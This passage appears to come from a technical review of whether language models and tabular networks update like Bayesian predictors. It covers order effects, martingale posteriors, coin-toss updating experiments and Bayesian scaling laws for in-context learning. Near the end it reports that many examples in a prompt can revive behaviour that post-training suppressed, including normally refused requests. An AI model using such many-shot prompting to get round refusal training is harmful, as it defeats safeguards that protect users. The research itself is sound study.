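The first term is the loss that remains after averaging the forecasts over orders, and $J$ is the loss added by using a single order. $J$ can't be negative, because the logarithm is concave. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.667, and a model forecasts 0.5 for one order of the examples and 0.7 for the other. The model's extra loss averages 0.043 bits over the two orders. The average forecast, 0.6, has an extra loss of 0.014 bits, so $J$ is the remaining 0.029 bits.

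Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss of two Qwen2.5 models after 256 observations. On coin tosses, it was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. On sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively. Before measuring the loss, they mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each forecast, which caps the loss from overconfident errors, so the figures describe the adjusted forecasts rather than the models' own.

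The 7-billion-parameter model's extra loss of 0.020 bits per toss was a fiftieth of the loss on a fair toss. But it was about seven times the extra loss of a Bayesian who doesn't know the bias, who after 256 tosses loses only about 0.003 bits per toss more than someone who does.

Most of that loss may come from order. Averaging over orders reduced the divergence on coin tosses to 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. Chlon and colleagues computed these figures with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so subtracting them from the earlier figures gives only a rough estimate of $J$.

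The benefit of averaging over orders varies widely between tasks and models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.0023 nats and didn't significantly improve its accuracy. On questions with evidence passages, averaging lowered log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A forecast can be close to the Bayesian one without being Bayesian, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a *plug-in* predictor, which forecasts the observed frequency. After four tosses, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the plug-in predictor. After 256 tosses, the two predictors nearly coincide, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. The four-toss gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the plug-in predictor gives an outcome that hasn't yet occurred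 a probability of zero (about 0.5% after the 1% mixing), and in 52% of the four-toss prompts one side of the coin hadn't yet come up.

Regression is a better test because, with little data, the Bayesian forecast is wider than that of a plug-in predictor, which treats the least-squares line as certain. After four pairs of digits, Qwen2.5-7B's forecast diverged from the Bayesian forecast by 0.77 bits and from the plug-in forecast by 1.43 bits. The model evidently allowed for some uncertainty about the line, but its forecast was still far from the Bayesian one. After 100 pairs, its divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.13 bits.

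Chlon and colleagues traced order effects to positional encoding by training small transformers on coin tosses with and without it. Without it, reordering the tosses changed the forecasts only by rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, which hides the order of the demonstrations but keeps the order of tokens within each one. On a Bayesian prediction task, this cut the variance between orders about 21-fold, while log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task in which the first demonstration had a special meaning, it raised log loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Sensitivity to order slightly hurts the model on coin tosses but is essential on other prompts, so a general-purpose model shouldn't treat every prompt as exchangeable.

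Another experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the counts that probes can read from its activations. Copying a small part of the activations from a prompt with one count of heads into a prompt with another count moved the forecast 85% to 88% of the way towards the first prompt's forecast. Copying random parts of similar size had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses a sufficient statistic to forecast tosses, but not that it represents a posterior.

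The reply works for someone who needs a single forecast, but not for the company that generates missing patients. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the observed share of heads plus 0.02. Near one half, this error raises the expected log loss by about 0.001 bits per toss. But if the forecaster starts with 100 real tosses and generates 1,000 more, the share of heads rises by about 0.05 on average, and it keeps rising as more tosses are generated. A forecaster can therefore lose very little on each forecast and still produce the kind of drift that Falck and colleagues observed.

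### Tabular models

TabPFN, the network trained on simulated tables, avoids the problem of positions because the order of the rows in its prompt doesn't affect its forecasts. Ignoring order isn't enough to make a generated sequence exchangeable. For example, the network that picks the more probable of the factory's biases also uses only the counts of heads and tails, yet its sequences aren't exchangeable.

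Besides forecasts, statisticians want a posterior from such networks for quantities such as a regression slope. A *martingale posterior* can supply one without an explicit prior. The analyst generates many future observations from the predictor, calculates the quantity on the extended dataset and repeats the process. If the predictor were Laplace's rule and the data were 7 heads in 10 tosses, the final shares of heads would average 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the exact posterior. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), which applies this method to TabPFN, notes that it recovers the ordinary posterior whenever the forecasts come from a Bayesian model.

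Researchers disagree about what to do when a model violates the martingale property. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) found that TabPFN violates it. According to *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026), Nagler and Rügamer therefore used TabPFN only for the first forecast and then switched to an updating rule that has the property by design.

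Ng and colleagues instead let TabPFN generate all the future labels, and they draw the inputs at random from earlier rows. They argue that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for the generated data to converge. In their tests, the estimates stabilized as the generated sequences grew longer, and the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. These results support using the method in practice, but they aren't evidence that TabPFN is Bayesian, because non-Bayesian methods can also produce accurate intervals.

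*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested coherence across columns instead of rows. One condition applies when a column is left out. Suppose a network gives a bottle of wine even odds of being red or white, and gives it a good rating with probability 0.8 if red and 0.4 if white. Without knowing the colour, it should forecast a good rating with probability 0.6, the average of the two. The stricter condition requires the same joint forecast whether the network predicts colour or rating first.

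Every network violated both conditions on every dataset, in classification and in regression. Disagreement was measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. Across ten classification datasets, TabPFN-3's average distance ranged from 0.006 to 0.051 on the first condition and from 0.017 to 0.063 on the second. Individual distances could be much larger, and for one wine, TabPFN-3's two joint forecasts differed by 0.66. Google's TabFM was the most consistent classifier overall.

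Klötergens and colleagues prove that such disagreements set a minimum for a network's error, since the true distribution satisfies both conditions. The two joint forecasts' KL divergences from the truth must add up to at least the squared distance between the forecasts. For that wine, the two forecasts therefore had a combined extra loss of at least $0.66^2\approx0.44$ nats.

They also point out that these violations don't refute the martingale property, which concerns rows. A violation also doesn't prove that a network isn't Bayesian, because the networks make one forecast from the table without the colour column and the other from the table with it. Suppose a table has two rows and two yes-or-no columns, A and B, and every entry is yes. The priors are uniform on the chance that B is yes and on the chance that A is yes for each value of B. An exact Bayesian who sees only column A forecasts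 another yes in A with probability 0.682. One who goes through B, using the full table to predict A from B, gets 0.688. With so little data, a small disagreement is legitimate, but it should shrink as the table grows, so it is unlikely to explain a distance as large as 0.66.

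## How language models update on evidence in the prompt

Martingale tests check for properties that Bayesian prediction has under every prior. Researchers can also give a language model evidence, measure how far its forecast moves, and compare this with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The comparison is easiest in log odds, because the prior and the evidence are then separate terms.

### Bayes' rule as addition

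For two hypotheses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, taking the logarithm of the odds gives

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(\theta_2\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta_1)}{p(x_i\mid\theta_2)}$$

Each observation adds a fixed amount. With the factory's coins, a head adds $\log4\approx1.39$ nats to the log odds on the 0.8 coin and a tail subtracts as much, whatever the prior and wherever the toss comes in the sequence. We can describe departures from the rule by putting coefficients on its terms:

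$$a\,\log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}+b\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma^{\,n-i}\,\ell_i$$

Bayes' rule sets all three coefficients to 1. Psychologists and economists have long described people with coefficients like these. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of human beliefs, uses one like $b$, where a value below 1 means a person underreacts to evidence and a value above 1 means they overreact. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead lets the coefficient on a model's initial log odds vary. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

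The table shows the resulting odds on the 0.8 coin after the same ten tosses in two orders.

| Forecaster | 7 heads, then 3 tails | 3 tails, then 7 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, even prior odds | 256 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| Bayes' rule, prior odds 1 to 9 | 28 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| Too little updating, $b=0.5$ | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Too much updating, $b=2$ | 65,536 to 1 | 65,536 to 1 |
| Recency weighting, $\gamma=0.8$ | 0.56 to 1 | 118 to 1 |

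A wrong prior shifts the log odds by the same amount no matter how many tosses follow, while the error from a wrong $b$ grows with the evidence. But a wrong $b$ looks just like a wrong likelihood. Someone who believes that the factory's biases are 1/3 and 2/3 would add only $\log2$ per head, half of $\log4$, even when applying Bayes' rule perfectly. Giving more weight to recent tosses is also reasonable if the coin's bias changes over time. Measuring an update is therefore not enough to identify the cause of an error.

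### Estimating a prior that nobody wrote down

The simplest way to estimate a language model's prior is to ask it for a forecast without giving it any evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models of up to about 8 billion parameters 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and found that every model favoured heads.

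Such a forecast reveals only the average of the prior. A forecast of 0.7 could come from certainty that the bias is 0.7, or from a 40% chance that the coin has two heads and a 60% chance that it is fair.

Repeated sampling can recover more of the prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) show a model some data and have it name a hypothesis. A program then generates new data from that hypothesis, and the cycle repeats with the model seeing only the new data. *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024) explains that this is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that in the long run samples hypotheses from the prior.

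Suppose a forecaster's prior gives the factory's 0.8 coin a probability of 0.75, and each round shows one toss. If the chain starts at the 0.2 coin, the probability that the forecaster names the 0.8 coin is 0.53 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.73 after three, and it converges to 0.75. It converges to the prior only if the forecaster samples hypotheses from its posterior. If the forecaster always named the more probable coin, it would choose the 0.8 coin after a head and the 0.2 coin after a tail, and the probability would settle at 0.5. The method therefore assumes the updating rule that other experiments test.

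Researchers can also fit a prior to many forecasts at once. The fitted prior helps predict further forecasts, but it can reflect errors that come from the likelihood or the updating rule.

### The same evidence in different forms

Experimenters can measure a model's forecast by reading its next-token probabilities, asking it to state a probability, or having it choose an answer. A Bayesian predictor derives all three from the same posterior. The chosen answer is the least informative, because "heads" is the best guess for a coin flip whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.95.

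In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that different ways of measuring how a model updates often give different results. They showed nine open chat models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses by 10 percentage points raised the next-token probability of heads by about 7 points, but raised the model's stated estimate by only 0.2 points. A summary of the same tosses, however, clearly moved the stated estimates of the smaller models.

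They also measured how firmly a model holds a forecast. Under Laplace's rule, 4 heads in 8 tosses and 32 in 64 both give a forecast of 0.5. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the forecast rises to 0.65 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. To measure this resistance, Li and colleagues fit the forecast after $m$ new tosses as a sum of the old share of heads times a slope $A$, the new share times a slope $S$, and a constant. The old evidence is then worth

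$$w=m\,\frac AS$$

new tosses. For Laplace's rule with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 64/82 and 16/82, so $w=64$. If a model understates all differences by the same factor, both slopes shrink equally and $w$ stays the same.

The table gives $w$ for 64 tosses in five of the larger models, which answered without first reasoning in text. One question was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and the other was about the probability of heads on the next toss.

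| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

For a Bayesian predictor, all the entries would be 64. The best explanation for the departures from 64 is a faulty updating rule. An unusual prior on the bias can't explain the gaps between a record and its summary, since the counts are a sufficient statistic under any prior. Treating summaries as less reliable could justify giving them less weight than a record, but not several times more. The dependence on the question is even harder to reconcile with a single posterior. An assumption that the coin drifts back towards fairness would move the forecast for a hundred tosses closer to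 one half, but it would shrink both slopes and leave $w$ unchanged.

The problem largely disappeared when Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned in text before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed the answer from the total. The 64 tosses then had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer was based on the wrong count.

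Of three proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight close to 64. Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users can't switch off, and the replies alone don't show how any of the three reached its answer. A model that computes Laplace's rule in writing gives Bayesian answers, but this is weak evidence that its forward pass performs Bayesian inference.

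Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than storing it. Consistent with this, copying the activations at the end of a long record into a short one barely moved the forecast and did not raise its weight. Chlon and colleagues had moved Qwen2.5-7B's forecast most of the way by copying activations between prompts. The experiments copied different activations in different models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

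### How far forecasts move

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven instruction-tuned models (3 to 70 billion parameters) a hundred coin tosses, one per message. After each toss, they asked for a prediction and compared the model's probability of "heads" with the probability given by Laplace's rule. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

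A wrong prior could produce either error. A strong prior on fair coins would hold the forecast near one half, and a prior that allowed only biases of 0.05 and 0.95 would push it to an extreme. But a prior can't explain why the smaller models gave visibly different forecasts when the same tosses arrived in a single message. The larger models' overreaction may also reflect how Samanta and colleagues measured it. They asked the models to "Predict the next flip", and the most accurate answer is always the more probable side. The probabilities may therefore show how sure a model was of its choice rather than its forecast for the coin.

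Gupta and colleagues report more favourable results. In their tests, three tosses in the prompt improved the forecasts a good deal, although even a hundred didn't bring them to the true bias. Larger models in the Pythia family were no better at this. In another test, the bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses. The researchers fitted a rule that multiplies the accumulated counts of heads and tails by $\gamma$ before adding each new toss. For the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88. At that value, the newest toss in a long sequence makes up about 12% of the total weight, whereas under Laplace's rule its share keeps shrinking towards zero as the sequence grows.

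They conclude that most errors come from bad priors rather than faulty updates. A $\gamma$ well below 1 is evidence against this, because $\gamma$ changes the update itself. It may still be a sensible response to the data, since the coin in this test did change. A stronger test of the updating rule would estimate $\gamma$ on coins that never change. If it stayed well below 1, the models would be discarding useful evidence, unless their priors allowed for the coin to change.

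Li and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In the next-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version, a record of 64 tosses had only as much weight as 17 new tosses, and extending a record beyond 32 tosses added hardly any weight. A $\gamma$ of about 0.96 would give the 64-toss record roughly the weight they found. Gupta and colleagues had fitted a $\gamma$ of 0.47 to the same model, so a single rate of forgetting doesn't describe it across prompts.

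### Updates measured against the model's own likelihoods

Coin tosses have known likelihoods, but most evidence doesn't. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the likelihoods from the model under test. One of their items asks whether a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They measured:

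- the log odds on the two authors without the evidence
- the log odds on the two authors with the evidence
- the log ratio of the probabilities that the model gives to the evidence after each author's name.

By Bayes' rule, the change in log odds should equal the log likelihood ratio. A model can pass this test even with a bad prior and false beliefs about novelists, because only the consistency of its probabilities matters. Changes unrelated to the ratios would have been strong evidence against Bayesian updating.

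Across 6,460 comparisons, the two quantities correlated at 0.48 to 0.74 in the tabulated models, and the correlation generally rose with model size. The slope is more informative, because a correlation stays the same when all updates are too small by the same factor. The slope was below 1 in every model, ranging from 0.30 in a small Falcon 3 model to 0.48 in a Qwen2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3.

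The low slopes ($b$ below 1) look like underreaction, but noise in the measured likelihoods would also lower them. If random error made up half the variance in the likelihood ratios, even a perfect Bayesian would show a slope of 0.5. The prompts also put the author and the evidence in opposite orders, and a language model may treat these as two different documents. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence phrases were less probable, which also suggests the choice of text mattered. They tested only pretrained models without later tuning.

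*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same kind of correlation to measure how models revise their estimate of an opponent's strategy. In early rounds, the models' internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated estimates did, but belief updating got worse as the games went on. A test based only on stated beliefs could therefore miss some of a model's inference.

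We can't tell whether an update is the right size without likelihoods. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how far 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved models towards the correct answer. Qwen3, answering without reasoning, moved by an average of 4.37 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Claude Opus 5 moved by only 1.39 decibans, a factor of 1.4. Opus 5 may have updated too little, but its prior may already have reflected much of the evidence, in which case Bayesian updating would also produce a smaller shift.

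### Abrupt shifts between hypotheses

The sequence 011011011 could come from a fair coin, but a repeating pattern is a better explanation. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 models progressively longer sequences of this kind and had them either judge whether the sequence was random or continue it. When the sequences were short, the models labeled them random or produced random-looking continuations. Beyond some length, the models rapidly shifted to high confidence in a pattern, and in some cases repeated it almost perfectly.

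Bigelow and colleagues take these sharp transitions as evidence that the models select the single most probable hypothesis, since averaging should produce gradual change. But averaging can also produce fairly sharp transitions. A toss that matches the pattern has probability one half under a fair coin and one under the pattern, so it adds $\log 2$ to the log odds on the pattern. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the posterior probability of the pattern is 3% after 5 matching tosses, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Selection would make the whole change at a single toss. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the log odds rise by about $\log 2$ per toss or jump.

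The random-looking sequences were not very random. When asked to simulate a weighted coin, GPT-3.5 roughly matched the requested share of tails but avoided long runs. This resembles the *gambler's fallacy*, in which people expect tails after a streak of heads. A simple formula reproduced part of this behaviour:

$$p(\text{tails})=2p-\text{share of tails in the last five tosses}$$

where $p$ is the requested probability, and results outside 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. If $p=0.5$ and four of the last five tosses were tails, the chance of another is only 0.2. Recent tails lower the forecast for tails, so the evidence has the wrong sign for inferring a coin's bias.

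This likelihood is wrong for a real coin because it treats independent tosses as dependent, but it could be right for text in which people made up the tosses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against GPT-3.5 as a model of coins than against Bayesian prediction of text.

### Probabilities stated in words

Stated probabilities can also contradict one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the same condition that the tabular networks violated when a column was left out. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and unrelated to the length of the models' reasoning. It also tended to accompany factually wrong answers.

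In an earlier test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probabilities of weather and political events. They combined the answers into identities such as

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Coherent answers satisfy the identity under any prior. The models' answers deviated from it systematically, in the same pattern as people's, though larger models deviated less.

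To explain this, Zhu and Griffiths use a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that the underlying probabilities are coherent but that each answer combines a few mental samples with a prior centred on one half. With 8 samples and a uniform prior, an underlying probability $\theta$ becomes $0.8\,\theta+0.1$ on average. If the three underlying probabilities in the identity are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the left side comes to 0.10 instead of 0.

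Each answer is Bayesian on its own, but the answers are incoherent together because the prior is applied separately to each one. The error is therefore in the rule that turns the underlying probabilities into answers. Random noise in the samples would also explain this pattern, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Models can also misjudge likelihoods when asked for them. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), models that had to state a log likelihood ratio directly gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to such values would make the forecast worse. It therefore helps to elicit the components separately, as *BASIL* (2025) does in a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. *BASIL* compares a model's stated posterior with the one that follows from its other stated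 probabilities, which tests the updating rule even if the prior and likelihoods are wrong.

### What instruction tuning changes

When Gupta and colleagues stated in the prompt that a coin lands on heads a given percentage of the time, models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 0.6 to 0.8, mostly regardless of the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models matched the percentage slightly better, especially when it was 0% or 100%. For an untuned model, the sentence may be weak evidence about how a document continues, while a tuned model has learned to treat such sentences as instructions.

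The effect on recency weighting is less clear. The table gives the fitted $\gamma$ for the three pairs of models that allow a comparison.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuned models generally rely more on recent tosses than untuned models do. But Mistral-7B relied less on them after tuning, so the effect probably depends on how the model is tuned.

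### Training models to imitate a Bayesian

If ordinary training doesn't produce good updating, developers can train for it directly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the recommendations of a Bayesian program. In their task, a simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has a fixed weight for each feature, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. Each choice is evidence against the weights under which another flight would have scored higher, so the assistant's recommendations should improve over the rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often rely on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest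 flight.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B from this work, one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the program in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. The original model agreed about one time in three, the rate expected by chance. When the first model disagreed with the program, it mostly favoured the program's second choice.

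A model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, does better than one trained on the true choices. By the log-loss identity, unlimited training on the true choices would also lead to Bayesian forecasts of those choices. But in the first round, the true choice depends on preferences about which the prompt contains no evidence, so the labels are noisy. The program's recommendations are easier to learn because they depend only on what the prompt contains. The comparison also favours the model trained on these recommendations, because the same program serves as the standard.

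Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference inside the networks. They used linear probes to read each model's estimates of the user's weights and fed these estimates to the exact Bayesian decision rule. The model trained on the Bayesian program did about as well as its estimates allowed. The model trained on true choices had less accurate estimates and didn't use all the information in them. Copying the first model's internal estimates into the second made the second agree with the program more often, but still less often than the first. The second model's errors therefore came partly from its inference about the user and partly from how it used that inference to choose.

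## Predicting behaviour from the number of examples

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability 0.01, and each example in the prompt is twice as likely if the behaviour is called for as if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with every example, so they are even after $\log_2 99\approx6.6$ examples. The log odds rise in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve because it can't go below 0 or above 1.

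| Starting probability | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples | 10 examples | 13 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Making the prior a hundred times lower delays the curve by about 6.7 examples. Someone who stopped testing the second behaviour after five examples would see almost no effect, although a dozen more would make the behaviour very likely. If language models update in this way, a formula fitted to short prompts could predict this increase before anyone observes it.

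### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, derive a formula of this kind. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from a quantity such as its size or, here, the number of examples $n$. Suppose there are $M$ possible tasks, where task $m$ has prior probability $\rho_m$ and gives each example the probability $P_m$. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of task $m$ is proportional to $\rho_mP_m^{\,n}$. Averaging the tasks' forecasts with these weights gives the probability of the next example:

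$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^M\rho_m\,P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_{m=1}^M\rho_m\,P_m^{\,n}}$$

In a simple case with two possible tasks, one has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.8, and the other has a prior of 0.99 and gives each example a probability of 0.4. The predicted probability of the next example starts at 0.404, passes 0.6 after seven examples and approaches 0.8 as more are added.

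Some examples are longer or more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues replace $n$ in the exponents with $Kn$, where $K$ is the learning efficiency. With $K=0.5$, the crossing point moves from 6.6 examples to 13.3. $K$ corresponds to the coefficient $b$ in the log-odds formula, so under Bayes' rule it equals 1 if each example counts as one independent observation.

The derivation is exact only if all the examples are identical. For varied examples, Arora and colleagues approximate by using average probabilities. For example, with the factory's 0.8 coin, a Bayesian predictor that has seen two tosses gives the next outcome a probability of 0.595 on average, while the formula gives 0.615.

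To fit the curves for several tasks together, they need the probability of each task's examples under every task, which makes $M^2$ numbers. Only $M$ of these are visible in the data, as the levels at which the curves flatten out. The version they call scoring-wise therefore assumes that all the wrong tasks give a prompt's examples the same probability. For a prompt from a task with prior $\rho$, the law then simplifies to

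$$p_n=P_{\text{wrong}}+(P_{\text{right}}-P_{\text{wrong}})\;\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+Kn\log\frac{P_{\text{right}}}{P_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ again converts log odds to a probability. This is an ordinary logistic curve with a lower level, an upper level, a midpoint and a slope. If $K$ were fixed at 1, the two levels would determine the slope, and the data could contradict the law. Once $K$ is free, any rising logistic curve between two probabilities fits the formula exactly. When several tasks share one $K$ and their priors have to sum to one, some of that constraint returns.

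### Fits to small networks

Arora and colleagues compared their laws with three that have no Bayesian derivation. Anil and colleagues (2024) had fitted two of these to language models. Under the power law, the log loss on the next example is $Cn^{-\alpha}+c$. The bounded power law, $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+c$, also levels off at small $n$. Under the third law, the log loss is a logistic function of $\log n$.

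Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents (GINC), using five equally common concepts. The networks with at least three layers learned in context. The table gives each law's root mean squared error as a fraction of the average probability it had to predict. For the last column, they fitted each law to the first 10% of each curve and tested it on the rest.

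| Law | Parameters for $M$ tasks | For five tasks | Error, whole curve fitted | Error, extrapolating from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, all probabilities free | $M^2+M+1$ | 31 | 0.0278 | 0.1561 |
| Bayesian, scoring-wise | $3M+1$ | 16 | 0.0284 | 0.0467 |
| Power | $3M$ | 15 | 0.0282 | 0.0664 |
| Bounded power | $4M$ | 20 | 0.0278 | 0.0668 |
| Logistic in $\log n$ | $4M$ | 20 | 0.0278 | 0.0665 |

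All the laws fit a complete curve about equally well. The scoring-wise law's extrapolation error was 30% lower than the power law's. The unrestricted Bayesian law extrapolated worst, because its many unobserved probabilities can take almost any value when only the start of a curve is available.

The law's advantage in extrapolation depends on how much of the curve it is fitted to. All the networks in the table above had the same number of training steps, which left the smaller ones undertrained. Arora and colleagues also trained a second set of networks of different sizes, using the same amount of computation for each. The errors for this set, averaged over five sizes, were as follows.

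| Share of the curve fitted | Bayesian, scoring-wise | Power | Bounded power | Logistic in $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law clearly outperforms the others only at 5%, which is roughly 5 to 13 examples. That is still useful to someone limited to short prompts. But a law can do best there because its restricted shape keeps it from fitting noise, even if the network doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

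A power law would also be consistent with the Bayesian account. Under Bayesian prediction, the excess loss soon vanishes when there are only a few distinct tasks, but it follows a power law when the tasks form a continuous range. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the excess loss per toss roughly halves when the number of tosses doubles. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that error on linear regression fell as $n^{-0.98}$, close to the optimal $n^{-1}$. Comparing how well the two curve shapes fit is therefore partly a comparison of priors over tasks.

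### Fits to instruction-tuned models

For a more realistic test, Arora and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets covered true-or-false statements, logic questions, three personality questionnaires and requests that the models normally refuse. Many models got worse near the end of their context window, so the researchers excluded the last 10% of the window from the fits.

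The average errors were 0.160 to 0.163 for the three versions of the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. These are errors on complete curves, and Arora and colleagues didn't report extrapolation for these models, so the evidence that the Bayesian law forecasts better than its rivals comes only from the small networks.

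Examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that post-training has suppressed. Arora and colleagues interpret their fits as evidence that such training mostly lowers the behaviour's prior probability without removing what the model knows about it. They support this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, but other fitted parameters changed as well as the prior. On the true-or-false statements, $K$ fell from 0.40 to 0.22, and the probability that the model approaches after many examples rose from 0.53 to 0.89. On the logic questions, $K$ rose from 0.033 to 1.54. If the parameters mean what their names suggest, tuning changed both how fast the model learns from examples and the probability it eventually approaches.

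The low values of $K$ are another difficulty. Eleven of the twelve fits to these two models gave a $K$ below 1, and at $K = 0.033$ it takes about thirty examples to produce the update that Bayes' rule gives for one. Successive examples may be partly redundant, which would justify a lower $K$. The fitted value of $P_{\text{wrong}}$ may also be inaccurate, since a curve that is already rising at the first example doesn't show its lower level. In either case, the fitted numbers can't simply be read as the model's beliefs.

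### One equation for examples and steering

Like prompting, *activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers add a vector to the network's internal activations while it processes a text. To find the vector's direction $d$, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and take the difference. They multiply $d$ by a magnitude $m$, so an activation $v$ becomes $v+m\,d$. A negative $m$ pushes the behaviour the other way.

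Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both methods into one equation. They compare a target concept, such as a personality trait, with its absence. After $N$ consistent examples and steering of magnitude $m$, the log odds on the target are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{target})}{1-p(\text{target})}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

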